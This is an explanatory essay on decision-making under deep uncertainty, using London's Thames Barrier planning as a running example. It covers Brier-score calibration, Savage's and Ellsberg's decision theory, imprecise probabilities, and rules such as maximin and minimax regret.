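# How reliable AI can be under deep uncertainty, and how well decision systems can judge their own accuracy

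## What deep uncertainty, accuracy and calibration mean

Deep uncertainty is a situation in which the people who have to decide do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system in front of them works, how probable its possible outcomes are, or even what those outcomes are. Policy analysts use the term for problems such as climate adaptation, energy supply and financial crises. Computer models, AI systems among them, produce forecasts for such decisions, and this raises two questions: whether a machine's judgement is more reliable there than a person's, and how well the machine can estimate its own accuracy. Both answers depend on what one means by "uncertain", "accurate" and "calibrated". (A forecaster is calibrated when, of the things it gives a 70% chance, about 70% happen.)

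London faces a decision of this kind. *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, guidance from the Environment Agency, which runs the barrier, lists seven options for the tidal defences, from upgrading the existing Thames Barrier to building a new one downstream with locks and a second set of gates. The Agency has to choose by 2040 and have the result operating by 2070, and it expects to need a barrier with locks by 2120 whichever option it picks. The balance of costs and benefits is very similar for four of the options. Sea level in the estuary could rise by as much as 1.15 metres by 2100 under the higher scenario in the UK's 2018 climate projections, according to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021), while the plan's alternative pathways can be adapted to a rise of more than 4 metres, according to Climate London's *APSP Pres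 2 Case Study Notes* (2021). Suppose a machine also forecasts a 90% chance that an upgraded barrier will protect the city until 2120. The planners would need to know what kind of probability this is before relying on it.

### Four kinds of not knowing

Part of the problem is risk, where people know the probabilities. Engineers designed the existing barrier to protect against a one-in-1,000-year event, according to Canada in Changing Climate's *Managing uncertainty in the appraisal of adaptation options for addressing sea-level rise*. If that rate stayed fixed and the years were independent, the chance of at least one such event in eighty years would be 1 − 0.999⁸⁰, or about 8%, which a city can budget for.

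The rate will not stay fixed, though, because the sea is rising. Planners can list the possible states, such as half a metre, one metre or two metres of rise (a state is one complete way the world might turn out, as the decision problem describes it). But they have no agreed probability for each state, and this lack is called ambiguity. Experts may also dispute the model itself, since two models can fit the same tide records and still give different projections for 2080. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) points out that scientists can project global mean temperature far more accurately than extreme rainfall in one particular watershed. The rainfall is what a flood manager cares about. Finally, there are outcomes that nobody has listed. A forecast divides 100% probability among the outcomes in its model, so an event outside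 the model gets no probability or falls into an "other" category whose probability somebody made up.

Much of this vocabulary comes from a distinction the economist Frank Knight made in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty", now called Knightian uncertainty by economists, for cases in which nobody can form such a group because the situation is too nearly unique. One of his examples is a manufacturer considering whether to enlarge his works. An insurer can count house fires, but the manufacturer has no sufficiently similar enlargements to count. Knight also allowed for events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement, which is close to the idea of an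 unlisted outcome.

Knight qualified his distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty more than its later users tend to. He wrote that the distinction makes no difference to conduct when only a single instance is involved, because a person turns an opinion into a fraction and treats it like any other probability. He also saw that one person's judgements in all sorts of situations could be grouped to find how often they were right. He thought that people do this constantly but could not put it into definite statistical form. Forecasting tournaments now do, at least for questions that resolve soon enough to be scored.

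Dent, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *The use of multiple models within an organisation*, object to citing Knight as proof that probability should not be used where uncertainty is "unmeasurable". They argue that if such a probability is subjective, so is an interval or a worst case. An analyst who uses intervals instead also loses probability's methods for combining uncertainties and may get results that depend heavily on the exact endpoints. (Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, discussed in the next section, goes further and derives probabilities from a person's preferences.) Their argument seems right against anyone who replaces an invented probability with an invented interval. It helps less when the parties reject one another's numbers outright, and Dent and colleagues themselves reserve the term "deep uncertainty" for cases with little prospect of consensus on any quantification.

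Disagreement is central to the usual definition as well. The IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, uses a three-part version that Lempert and colleagues quote and that RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also adopts. Deep uncertainty exists when experts or stakeholders do not know or cannot agree on

1. the conceptual models that describe how the driving forces in a system relate to one another,
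2. the probability distributions for its key variables and parameters, and/or
3. how to weigh and value the alternative outcomes.

An older definition of deep uncertainty, which *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* credits to Lempert and colleagues in 2003, also covers the system's boundaries and the choice of which outcomes matter.

Deep uncertainty can include disagreement about values, which no forecast could settle. For example, the Environment Agency accepts a growing risk of flooding in the marshes of the outer Thames estuary because better defences there would benefit very few properties. Even a perfect forecast of every tide until 2120 would not determine whether that risk is acceptable.

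Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that advice built on predictions can, in these conditions, undermine trust and hinder good decisions. Planners still need predictions, though. London's flood defence plan fixes how high the walls must rise but lets the dates depend on the latest projections, so somebody has to judge how good those projections are. The plan's first full review, described in the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, brought the deadline for the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier forward from 2065 to 2050.

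### Scoring a probability

The standard score for probabilities of yes-or-no events is the Brier score, which dates from 1950. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, gives it as

$$Br = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(p_n - y_n)^2$$

where $p_n$ is the stated probability and $y_n$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better.

Two forecasters predict the chance of rain on each of ten days, three of which turn out rainy. Forecaster A predicts 0.3 every day. A's squared error is 0.7² = 0.49 on each rainy day and 0.3² = 0.09 on each dry day, so A's score is (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.21. Forecaster B predicts 0.8 on three days, two of them rainy, and 0.1 on the other seven, one of them rainy. B's squared errors add up to 0.72 for the first group and 0.87 for the second, so B's score is (0.72 + 0.87) / 10 = 0.159.

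A is perfectly calibrated: it said 30%, and it rained on 30% of the days. B said 80% where the frequency was 67%, and 10% where it was 14%. So B has the worse calibration and the better score. The split that Allan Murphy published in 1973 shows why:

$$Br = \text{calibration error} - \text{resolution} + \text{base uncertainty}$$

Calibration error is the squared gap between the stated probability and the frequency of rain on days given that probability, averaged over all the days. Meteorologists call it "reliability", which is confusing because lower is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between the frequency of rain at each stated probability and the overall frequency of rain. It measures how well the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. Base uncertainty is the overall frequency of rain times the overall frequency of dry days, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. It depends only on the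 weather, so the forecaster can't change it.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution | Base uncertainty | Right calls at a 50% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 0.3 | 0.210 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 7 of 10 |
| B: 0.8 or 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.007 | 0.058 | 0.210 | 8 of 10 |
| C: certain and always wrong | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0 of 10 |

Calibration is different from accuracy. A is calibrated by knowing only the climate, and nothing about any particular day. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the case of C, who is certain of rain on every dry day and certain of no rain on every wet day. C has the highest possible resolution despite always being wrong, because resolution ignores whether forecasts point the right way. Someone who noticed the pattern could reverse C's forecasts and be right every time.

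A little overconfidence can worsen a forecaster's score more than real knowledge improves it. Siegert constructs a forecaster who faces six equally common kinds of case, with true probabilities from 5% to 55%. The forecaster states the exact probability for five of them but says 100% for the sixth, where the true probability is 55%. The overall frequency is again 30%, so base uncertainty is again 0.21. Adding the calibration error of about 0.034 and subtracting the resolution of about 0.029 gives a score of about 0.215, slightly worse than A's.

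*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) reports agreement on what the three terms mean and a continuing debate over their exact form. Part of the difficulty is estimating them from limited data. B said 0.8 on three days and could not have come out perfectly calibrated, because the frequency of rain over three days can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. Even if 0.8 was the true chance of rain, two rainy days out of three would occur 38% of the time. The usual estimate of calibration error therefore tends to be too high in small samples. In Siegert's simulations, each with 250 forecasts, it exceeded the true value of 0.034 by about 0.003 on average. The ten days used here to illustrate the definition are far too few to show that B is poorly calibrated.

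Machine learning research often reports a different number, the expected calibration error. Researchers compute it by sorting a system's answers into bins by stated confidence, taking the absolute gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averaging the gaps, weighted by bin size. The same method works for forecast chances of rain, with the frequency of rain replacing the share of right answers. B's error is 0.3 × 0.133 + 0.7 × 0.043 = 0.07. Siegert's overconfident forecaster has almost the same error, 0.075, although B comfortably beats A and Siegert's forecaster loses to A. The error also depends on the choice of bins. If all ten of B's forecasts go into one bin, the average forecast is 0.31 and the frequency of rain is 0.30, so the error falls to 0.01 even though the forecasts are the same.

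There is also a question of incentives. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Suppose the forecaster believes $p$ and reports $q$. The expected Brier score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

which is smallest at $q = p$ and nowhere else. Compare the plain absolute error. Someone who believes 0.3 expects an error of 0.42 from saying so and only 0.30 from saying 0, so the rule pays the forecaster to feign certainty. Expected calibration error fails in the opposite direction: B could bring it down to zero by throwing away what it knows and copying A. A proper score, as *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) explains, judges calibration together with sharpness, that is, with how far the forecasts commit themselves. Nor is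 the split peculiar to the Brier score. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extends it to strictly proper scores for any event with a finite list of outcomes.

### What a system can claim about itself

A self-assessment is a system's own estimate of whether an answer is right, or of how accurate or calibrated it is in general. The word covers three claims that people easily run together. In the London case they might read:

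- This answer is right: the upgraded barrier will hold until 2120.
- My confidence is calibrated: of the things I give 90%, about 90% happen.
- My model fits this situation: the records I learned from are a guide to this estuary in the 2080s.

A claim about one answer proves true or false when someone can check it against a label, the known correct outcome. Calibration is a property of a whole class of answers, and it can hold while many individual answers are wrong. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight separated an opinion from the confidence people have in it, and observed that what they do depends as much on the confidence as on the opinion. He thought this confidence was largely independent of how good the judgement is.

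The claim about fit is different because the system's past scores cannot show whether it is true. If forecaster A moves to a season in which it rains on six days out of ten and still forecasts 0.3, its score worsens to 0.33, of which 0.09 is calibration error. Nothing in the forecasts themselves signals the change. A's perfect calibration depended on the first ten days as well as on A. Dent and colleagues describe the same mistake in professional modelling, where a study states its uncertainty under strong assumptions and readers then treat the figure as unconditional. They list several things that can make a model fit poorly, including coarse resolution, changing rules (such as market regulations) and unpredictable human behaviour. A 90% figure for the Thames that leaves these out is conditional on the model being right.

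Anyone who says that a machine is "more reliable than humans" has to specify, among other things, which humans and which task. The duty officer at the barrier, a panel of hydrologists and a team of superforecasters (people selected for exceptionally accurate records in forecasting tournaments) differ greatly in forecasting skill. The task matters because people can go wrong in different ways. Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* lists four: in perceiving the present, in inferring what will happen if they do nothing, in inferring what their action will change, and in carrying the action out. It then remarks in passing that machines, generally speaking, "do not make mistakes". The machines of Knight's day had their advantage in carrying out the action, whereas a forecasting model does the perceiving and inferring, and can get any of it wrong.

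The choice of measure matters because it can reverse the ranking, as it does for A and B. A good score also doesn't guarantee a good decision. The Brier score gives the same penalty, 0.49, to a 30% forecast followed by a flood and a 70% forecast followed by no flood. For London, the first mistake could put streets under water. The second is less serious, but frequent barrier closures leave less time for maintenance, harm water quality upstream and delay shipping.

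Forecasts of tonight's tide can be checked against what happens. The Environment Agency closes the barrier whenever forecasts show water overtopping the upstream walls, so a machine and a human forecaster could build up comparable records over several winters. One of the seven options, storing flood water in four areas of marsh, would need more reliable flood forecasting than London now has. The choice among the seven is harder to check. If the Agency upgrades the old barrier and it holds until 2120, that single outcome will be consistent with the machine's 90% forecast, but also with a forecast of 60%. No record will ever show how a new barrier at Long Reach would have performed.

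## Decision theory when probabilities are not precise

The Environment Agency has to choose a flood defence for London although experts have no agreed probability for each possible rise in sea level. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, the decision-maker then supplies a probability of her own. For each option she takes every state, multiplies the utility of the outcome (how good it is by her own lights) by the probability of the state, and adds up the results. She picks the option with the highest total. In symbols, the expected utility of an option $f$ is

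$$U(f) = \sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s))$$

where $P(s)$ is the probability of state $s$ and $u(f(s))$ is the utility of what $f$ leads to in that state. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the best-known argument for deciding this way even when nobody has measured the probabilities.

### What Savage proved

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, started from preferences between options, which he called acts. An act assigns an outcome to every state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a cook making an omelette who has one more egg, which may be rotten. If she cracks it into the bowl, a fresh egg gives her a large omelette and a rotten one ruins everything. If she leaves it out, she gets a small omelette either way. Suppose she values the large omelette at 10, the small one at 8 and the ruined one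 at 0. If the egg has a probability $p$ of being rotten, cracking it is worth $10(1-p)$, so she should crack it when $p$ is below 0.2.

Savage ran this reasoning backwards, from the choices to the probability. He stated conditions on a person's preferences, called axioms, and proved that anyone who meets them chooses as if she held one precise probability for every event and maximised expected utility with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists six axioms, which come to this:

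1. She can rank any two acts, and her rankings never run in a circle.
2. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, her preference between them does not depend on what that shared outcome is. This is the sure-thing principle.
3. She ranks outcomes the same way whichever state occurs.
4. Which of two events she would rather stake a prize on does not depend on the prize.
5. She is not indifferent between all acts.
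6. She can divide the states into events so improbable that changing the outcome in any one of them does not overturn a strict preference.

The probability comes from comparisons between bets. Suppose the cook can choose between a prize if the egg is rotten and the same prize if three tosses of a coin all land heads. If she prefers the coin, she is treating a rotten egg as less likely than one in eight, provided she treats all eight sequences of tosses as equally likely. Comparisons with more tosses can determine her probability to any number of decimal places.

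Binmore (2017) points out in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage's formal theory does not require a person's probabilities to be accurate. A roulette player who feels lucky can satisfy every axiom even though her probabilities differ from the wheel's, so consistency does not ensure good calibration.

The theorem also requires preferences over some odd acts, because it covers every pairing of states with outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone choosing drinks for the weekend. Lemonade is better on a hot day, so for the outcome to have the same value in every state, it has to be "I drink lemonade in hot weather". But then there must also be an act that produces this outcome when the weather is cold, and it is hard to see why a rational person would have preferences about such an act.

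Savage did not think his theory applied to everything. His son quotes him in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020) summing up the theory with the proverb "Look before you leap" and the opposing view with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". *Making decisions in large worlds* describes a small world as one in which it is always feasible to look before leaping. Binmore reports that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use the theory outside a small world.

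The reason, on Binmore's reading, is that a person has to make her beliefs consistent before the axioms apply to her. She starts with gut feelings, asks what she would believe after each thing she might learn, and revises the answers that conflict until they all fit together. Savage did this himself in Paris, changing his answers after the economist Maurice Allais showed him that they were inconsistent. But a person can finish this process only if she can foresee every piece of information that might reach her, which nobody planning for the Thames in 2120 can do.

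Savage also admitted that his theory could not distinguish the probabilities a person feels sure of from those she feels unsure of. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, based his famous example on this limitation.

### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and there are four bets on its colour.

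| Bet on | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Ellsberg found that people most often preferred betting on red to betting on black, and betting on black or yellow to betting on red or yellow. In both cases they chose the bet with a known chance of winning, which is 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black or yellow.

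No single set of probabilities fits both choices. If $r$, $b$ and $y$ are the probabilities of the three colours, someone who maximises expected utility and prefers red to black must have $r > b$. But if she also prefers black or yellow to red or yellow, then $b + y > r + y$, so $b > r$. These choices violate the sure-thing principle. The bets on red and on black both pay nothing on yellow, and the other two bets are the same pair with $100 added on yellow. Under the principle, this shared outcome should not affect which bet people prefer, yet they reverse their preference when it changes.

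Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, called such behaviour "deliberate and orderly". He was interested in what people chose after reflection, and he presented his bets to leading theorists, most of them at seminars in 1959 and 1960. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu followed the axioms, but Savage, whom Ellsberg tested in 1958, violated them and stood by his choices.

*Savage Revisited* (Shafer, 1986) challenges the defence that the axioms describe how people should choose, however they actually choose. It argues that Savage's case for the axioms as norms itself relies on assumptions that experiments have refuted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), the pattern of choices in Ellsberg's urn experiment is robust among many subjects, but some experiments suggest that it is rarer than researchers usually suppose. The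 entry also describes an alternative explanation by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, that people suspect whoever offers a bet has an advantage over them. On this explanation, someone with precise probabilities who allows for that suspicion can choose as Ellsberg's subjects did.

Howard Raiffa used a coin toss to argue against this pattern of preferences. In one package of bets, you bet on red if the coin lands heads and on black or yellow if it lands tails. In the other, you bet on black if it lands heads and on red or yellow if it lands tails. Someone with Ellsberg's preferences prefers the first package's bet whichever way the coin lands. But both packages give exactly a 50% chance of $100 whatever colour is drawn. If the ball is red, the first package wins on heads and the second wins on tails. Ellsberg answered that Raiffa had either changed the problem or relied on a preference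 that was not compelling. This answer seems weak on its own, but later theorists worked out that it requires accepting that mixing two ambiguous bets can remove their ambiguity.

### Choosing by the worst probability

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler made this idea precise in 1989. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, replaced the single probability with a set $C$ of them. The decision-maker values an act by its expected utility under whichever probability in the set is worst for that act:

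$$J(f) = \min_{p \in C}\; \sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s))$$

She then chooses the act with the highest $J$. Maximin, by contrast, ranks acts by their worst outcome and uses no probabilities. It cannot explain the choices in the urn example, because every bet there has the same worst outcome, $0.

The chance of black, $b$, can be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and utility is in dollars. A bet on red is worth $33.33 under every probability in the set. A bet on black is worth nothing in its worst case, $b = 0$. A bet on red or yellow wins with probability $1 - b$, so in its worst case, $b = 2/3$, it is worth $33.33. A bet on black or yellow is worth $66.67 whatever $b$ is. The rule therefore picks red over black, and black or yellow over red or yellow, as most of Ellsberg's subjects did.

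Gilboa and Schmeidler, like Savage, derived their formula from axioms. Most of what is new comes from two of them. Under the first, mixing two acts with the same sure thing never reverses a preference between them, but mixing them with an uncertain act may, which blocks Raiffa's argument. Under the second, uncertainty aversion, a person who is indifferent between two acts likes a mixture of them at least as well. In the urn, a bet on black and a bet on yellow are each worth nothing when judged by the worst case. If a coin decides which of the two colours you bet on, the chance of winning is $\tfrac{1}{2}b + \tfrac{1}{2}(\tfrac{2}{3} - b) = \tfrac{1}{3}$ for every possible mix of balls, so the mixed bet is worth $33.33.

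The rule can look absurdly cautious. With the full range for $b$, a person would rather have one cent for certain than $100 if the ball is black, even though up to 60 of the 90 balls may be black. But the set $C$ comes from the person's preferences and does not have to contain everything the evidence allows. Any range for $b$ that extends to both sides of 1/3 produces Ellsberg's pattern. If she considers only values from 0.3 to 0.4, the bet on black is worth $30.

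For London, much therefore depends on who sets the range. Suppose a stronger barrier costs 10 units more than a weaker one and prevents a loss of 50 if the sea rises by more than a metre, which experts give a chance of between 5% and 30%. Without the stronger barrier, the worst expected loss is 15, which is more than the extra cost of 10, so the rule selects the stronger barrier. If the experts lower only the top of their range, to 15%, the worst expected loss falls to 7.5 and the rule selects the weaker one. This is an example of Dent and colleagues' objection that results from intervals can depend heavily on the exact endpoints.

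Ellsberg's own, milder rule averages the worst case with a best estimate, weighting the estimate by $\rho$, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses the person's confidence in it. Ellsberg described people who choose this way as acting as if the worst case were somewhat more likely than they estimate, though they do not actually expect it.

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed another alternative in 2005, the smooth ambiguity model. Here the decision-maker gives each probability distribution $p$ that she considers possible a weight $\mu(p)$, and values an act at

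$$V(f) = \sum_p \mu(p)\;\varphi\!\left(\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s))\right)$$

If $\varphi$ is a straight line, the weighted distributions average into a single one and the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. If $\varphi$ flattens as it rises, like a square root, a shortfall in expected utility under one distribution counts for more than an equally large gain under another. The more sharply $\varphi$ bends, the closer the model comes to ranking options by their worst-case expected utility.

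The table gives the value of each bet as a sure sum of money. For Ellsberg's rule, $\rho$ is 1/4 and the best estimate is that the three colours are equally likely. For the smooth model, $\varphi$ is the square root and every value of $b$ from 0 to 2/3 has equal weight, so the sum over $p$ becomes an integral.

| Bet on | Chance of winning | Maxmin | Ellsberg's rule | Smooth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
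| red | 1/3 | $33.33 | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| black | $b$ | $0 | $8.33 | $29.63 |
| red or yellow | $1-b$ | $33.33 | $41.67 | $65.21 |
| black or yellow | 2/3 | $66.67 | $66.67 | $66.67 |

All three rules reproduce the pattern. The smooth model has the advantage of separating a person's beliefs ($\mu$) from her dislike of ambiguity ($\varphi$). But it is demanding, because someone who could not assign a probability to black must now assign one to every possible probability of black.

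### Sets of probabilities as beliefs

Philosophers use sets of probabilities to describe what a person believes as well as how she chooses. A degree of belief, which they call a credence, is imprecise when a set of numbers represents it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion, and the person believes only what all the members agree on.

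The main argument for imprecise probabilities is that they can reflect how much evidence a person has. Suppose one coin has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses, and nobody has ever tossed or examined another. Someone who uses precise probabilities may well give both a 50% chance of heads, although she has a great deal of evidence about the first and none about the second. Someone who uses imprecise probabilities can give the untested coin the whole range from 0 to 1.

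The precise believer can answer that new evidence changes her probabilities for the two coins by different amounts. If she starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely, one head raises her probability of heads for the untested coin from 1/2 to 2/3. For the tested coin, which landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses, another head raises it only from 0.5 to about 0.505. This distinguishes the two coins but, as the encyclopedia entry notes, gives her no reason to prefer betting on the tested one.

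She also cannot always express ignorance by spreading her probability evenly. The same entry reports that Jake Chandler showed the result depends on how she describes the quantity. Climate scientists can describe ice in clouds by how long it stays there or by how fast it falls, and one is roughly the inverse of the other. Suppose the residence time is between 1 and 2 units. An even spread over times gives a probability of 1/2 that it is below 1.5. An even spread over the inverse, from 1/2 to 1, gives 2/3 for the same event.

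A set of probabilities can also preserve disagreement that an average would distort. Suppose one engineer gives a storm surge and a gate failure a probability of 1/3 each, a colleague gives each 2/3, and both consider the two events independent. Averaging their opinions puts the chance of both events happening at 5/18, or about 28%. The averaged chance of each event is 1/2, so independence would give 25%. The average therefore implies a correlation between surges and gate failures that both engineers deny. A Bayesian could reply that the correlation simply reflects not knowing which engineer is right. That seems fair if somebody outside the dispute is doing the averaging, but the average is still a poor summary of what the two engineers agree on.

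When the best option depends on which probability in a person's set is used, the set may not determine what she should do. Under a rule that Truman Bewley proposed in 1986, she leaves the status quo only if the change is better under every probability in the set. In the example of the two barriers, the stronger one is the better choice at 30% and the worse one at 5%, so she is undecided and stays with whatever was already planned. This differs from indifference, because making one barrier slightly cheaper would break a tie but might leave her still undecided.

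### The case for precise probabilities

Bayesians have long argued that anyone whose beliefs do not behave like probabilities can be led to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Someone who pays 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't, spends £1.20 and gets back £1. The argument shows that each probability must also be a single number only if we assume that people are always willing to take one side or the other of any bet. Binmore questions whether any financier or industrialist has ever felt bound to do so. Bradley, in a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics that uses flood defences as an example, also denies that the guaranteed-loss argument proves probability theory is the only adequate model of uncertainty.

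Someone with imprecise probabilities can avoid a guaranteed loss by buying bets only at or below the lowest price in her range and selling only at or above the highest. Each trade then has an expected gain of zero or more under every probability in her set, and so does any combination of trades. A combination that lost money in every state would have a negative expected gain, so her trades cannot add up to one.

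Trades made at different times cause more trouble. Suppose a person who judges by the worst case holds the ticket on red or yellow. She pays a cent to exchange it for the ticket on black or yellow, which she values more. Someone then draws a ball and tells her whether it is yellow. If it is yellow, both tickets win and she has wasted a cent. If it is not, her new ticket wins only on black, which now has a chance between 0 and 2/3, while red has a chance between 1/3 and 1. So she pays another cent to get her old ticket back. Whatever the ball's colour, she ends up with less money than if she had kept her original ticket.

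She can avoid this by foreseeing that she will want to switch back and declining the initial trade. But if nobody told her about the yellow ball, she could hold the ticket she values at $66.67 instead of the one she values at $33.33, so she would pay up to about $33 not to be told. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a person with precise probabilities never expects to lose by learning something for free. Alternatively, she can make a plan at the start and stick to it, even though she will want to break it when she hears the news.

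Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, used a simpler sequence of bets to argue that perfectly rational people always have precise credences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a coin has an unknown bias and you know you will be offered two bets, one after the other. Bet A loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails. Bet B wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Taking both guarantees a gain of 5, so refusing both seems irrational. Someone with a precise probability will never refuse both, because the two expected gains add up to 5, so at least one is positive. Elga argued that no decision rule for imprecise credences could rule out refusing both.

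Chandler showed that at least one version of the imprecise model meets a slightly weaker form of Elga's principle, and Elga has acknowledged in an erratum that some imprecise rules do forbid refusing both bets. This can happen with maxmin. If the chance of heads can be anywhere from 0 to 1, each bet on its own has a worst expected value of −10. But a person who has accepted A can turn a possible loss of 10 into a certain gain of 5 by accepting B. If she looks ahead, she will see this and accept both bets.

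Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele argue instead that it can be permissible to refuse both bets, and that the rule Chandler favours gives counterintuitive results in other problems. The encyclopedia entry adds that Elga's reasoning, if it worked, would also prove that any two goods can be compared. His argument seems to me less a proof than a practical point that anyone with imprecise beliefs has to think about a sequence of decisions as a whole, which London's planners would have to do anyway.

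Dilation, in which new evidence widens your range of credences, is a stranger problem. In Roger White's example, someone knows whether a proposition is true, and you know nothing about it. He writes the proposition on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, with whichever is true on the heads side, and paints over the coin's markings so that you can't tell which side is heads. He tosses the coin and it lands with the proposition facing up. Before you looked, your credence in heads was exactly 1/2. Now you know that the coin landed heads if and only if the proposition is true, so your credence in heads must match your credence in the proposition, which is the whole range from 0 to 1. The same would have happened if the negation had landed face up. White objects that if you know you will end up with that range whatever you see, you should have it already.

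Defenders reply that the two results only look alike. A committee member who is confident of the proposition moves towards heads when the coin lands with the proposition face up, and towards tails when it lands with the negation face up. The set therefore contains different opinions in the two cases, even though the range is the same. If people with precise credences disagreed about the proposition, their credences in heads would also spread out, and none of them would have reasoned badly. In *Comparative Opinion Loss*, Eva and Stern show that similar losses of opinion arise in a much broader class of theories, so dilation is not peculiar to imprecise credences.

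Complete ignorance causes a more serious difficulty, because someone who starts with the full range from 0 to 1 for a hypothesis can never narrow it. Evidence that is nine times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false will raise every credence strictly between 0 and 1, but the raised credences still fill the whole range. Peter Walley, a founder of the theory, accepted this and recommended starting with a slightly narrower range. The same evidence then narrows a range of 0.1–0.9 to about 0.5–0.99. But a completely ignorant person has no grounds for choosing 0.1 and 0.9 as the starting limits.

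### Outcomes nobody listed

A set of probabilities still assumes a fixed list of states. Being unaware of an outcome is different from giving it a probability of zero. Someone who gives green balls zero probability will bet that the next ball is not green, while someone who has never thought of green has no view about either side of that bet. If a green ball appears, the second person cannot use Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, because it works by ruling out states that were already on her list. Binmore argues that after such a surprise it can be rational to rethink everything, and that doing so may reverse earlier judgements about which of two familiar events is more likely.

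Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a more orderly rule in 2013, which they called reverse Bayesianism. When a person discovers a new outcome, she takes probability away from the old events in proportion, so that their ratios stay the same. For any two events $E$ and $F$ that she already knew about and gave some probability,

$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(E)}{P_{\text{new}}(F)} = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(E)}{P_{\text{old}}(F)}$$

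Suppose she gave red, black and yellow 1/3 each and now gives green 1/10. The other three colours drop to 3/10 each. If she later learns that the ball is not green, ordinary Bayesian updating returns them to 1/3, which explains the name. She might instead discover that an old state divides into finer ones, for instance by noticing that some of the red balls have stripes. The finer states then share the old state's probability.

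The rule fails if the discovery carries information about the old events. If the green balls turn out to be repainted yellow ones, yellow should lose probability but black should not. A defender can reply that the person first assigns green some probability and then updates on learning that the balls were repainted. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that becoming aware of a possibility can change how likely the old ones seem before any further evidence comes in.

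Reverse Bayesianism also doesn't determine how much probability the new outcome should get, and it applies only after the discovery. In 2017 Karni and Vierø extended the theory to people who suspect that their list is incomplete. Such a person gives some probability to "something I cannot describe", and her choices reveal that probability and how much she fears or welcomes the unknown outcome. As with Savage's theorem, measuring her probability this way doesn't make it accurate. Planners could judge whether 5% is a sensible allowance for surprises on the Thames by counting how often earlier flood plans met something that nobody had listed, but they would first have to decide which plans are similar enough to include.

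## Decision rules that need no probabilities

Planners who distrust all the available probabilities can still compare their options by payoffs alone. Suppose London has three options, and an invented table gives the net benefit of each if the sea rises a little, moderately or a lot. Option A patches up the existing barrier, which works well if the sea rises only a little. Option B is an expensive new barrier that gives the same net benefit however much the sea rises. Option C is a partial upgrade.

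| Option | Small rise | Moderate rise | Large rise | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: patch | 12 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5.67 |
| B: new barrier | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4.00 |
| C: upgrade | 9 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5.33 |

Maximin, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, looks only at the worst payoff and picks B.

Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951. An option's regret in a state is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in that state. If the sea rises a little, the best payoff is 12, so B has a regret of 8 and C has a regret of 3. The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is C.

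Equal weighting, usually credited to Pierre-Simon Laplace, treats the three states as equally likely and picks the highest average. That is A.

Leonid Hurwicz offered a compromise between optimism and pessimism in 1951. The decision-maker chooses a weight $\alpha$ for the best payoff of each option and gives the rest of the weight to the worst:

$$H(f) = \alpha \max_s u(f(s)) + (1-\alpha)\min_s u(f(s))$$

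A scores $12\alpha$, B scores 4 and C scores $1 + 8\alpha$. So B wins when $\alpha$ is below 1/3, and A wins when it is above 1/3. C never wins, because its advantage is in the middle state, which the rule ignores.
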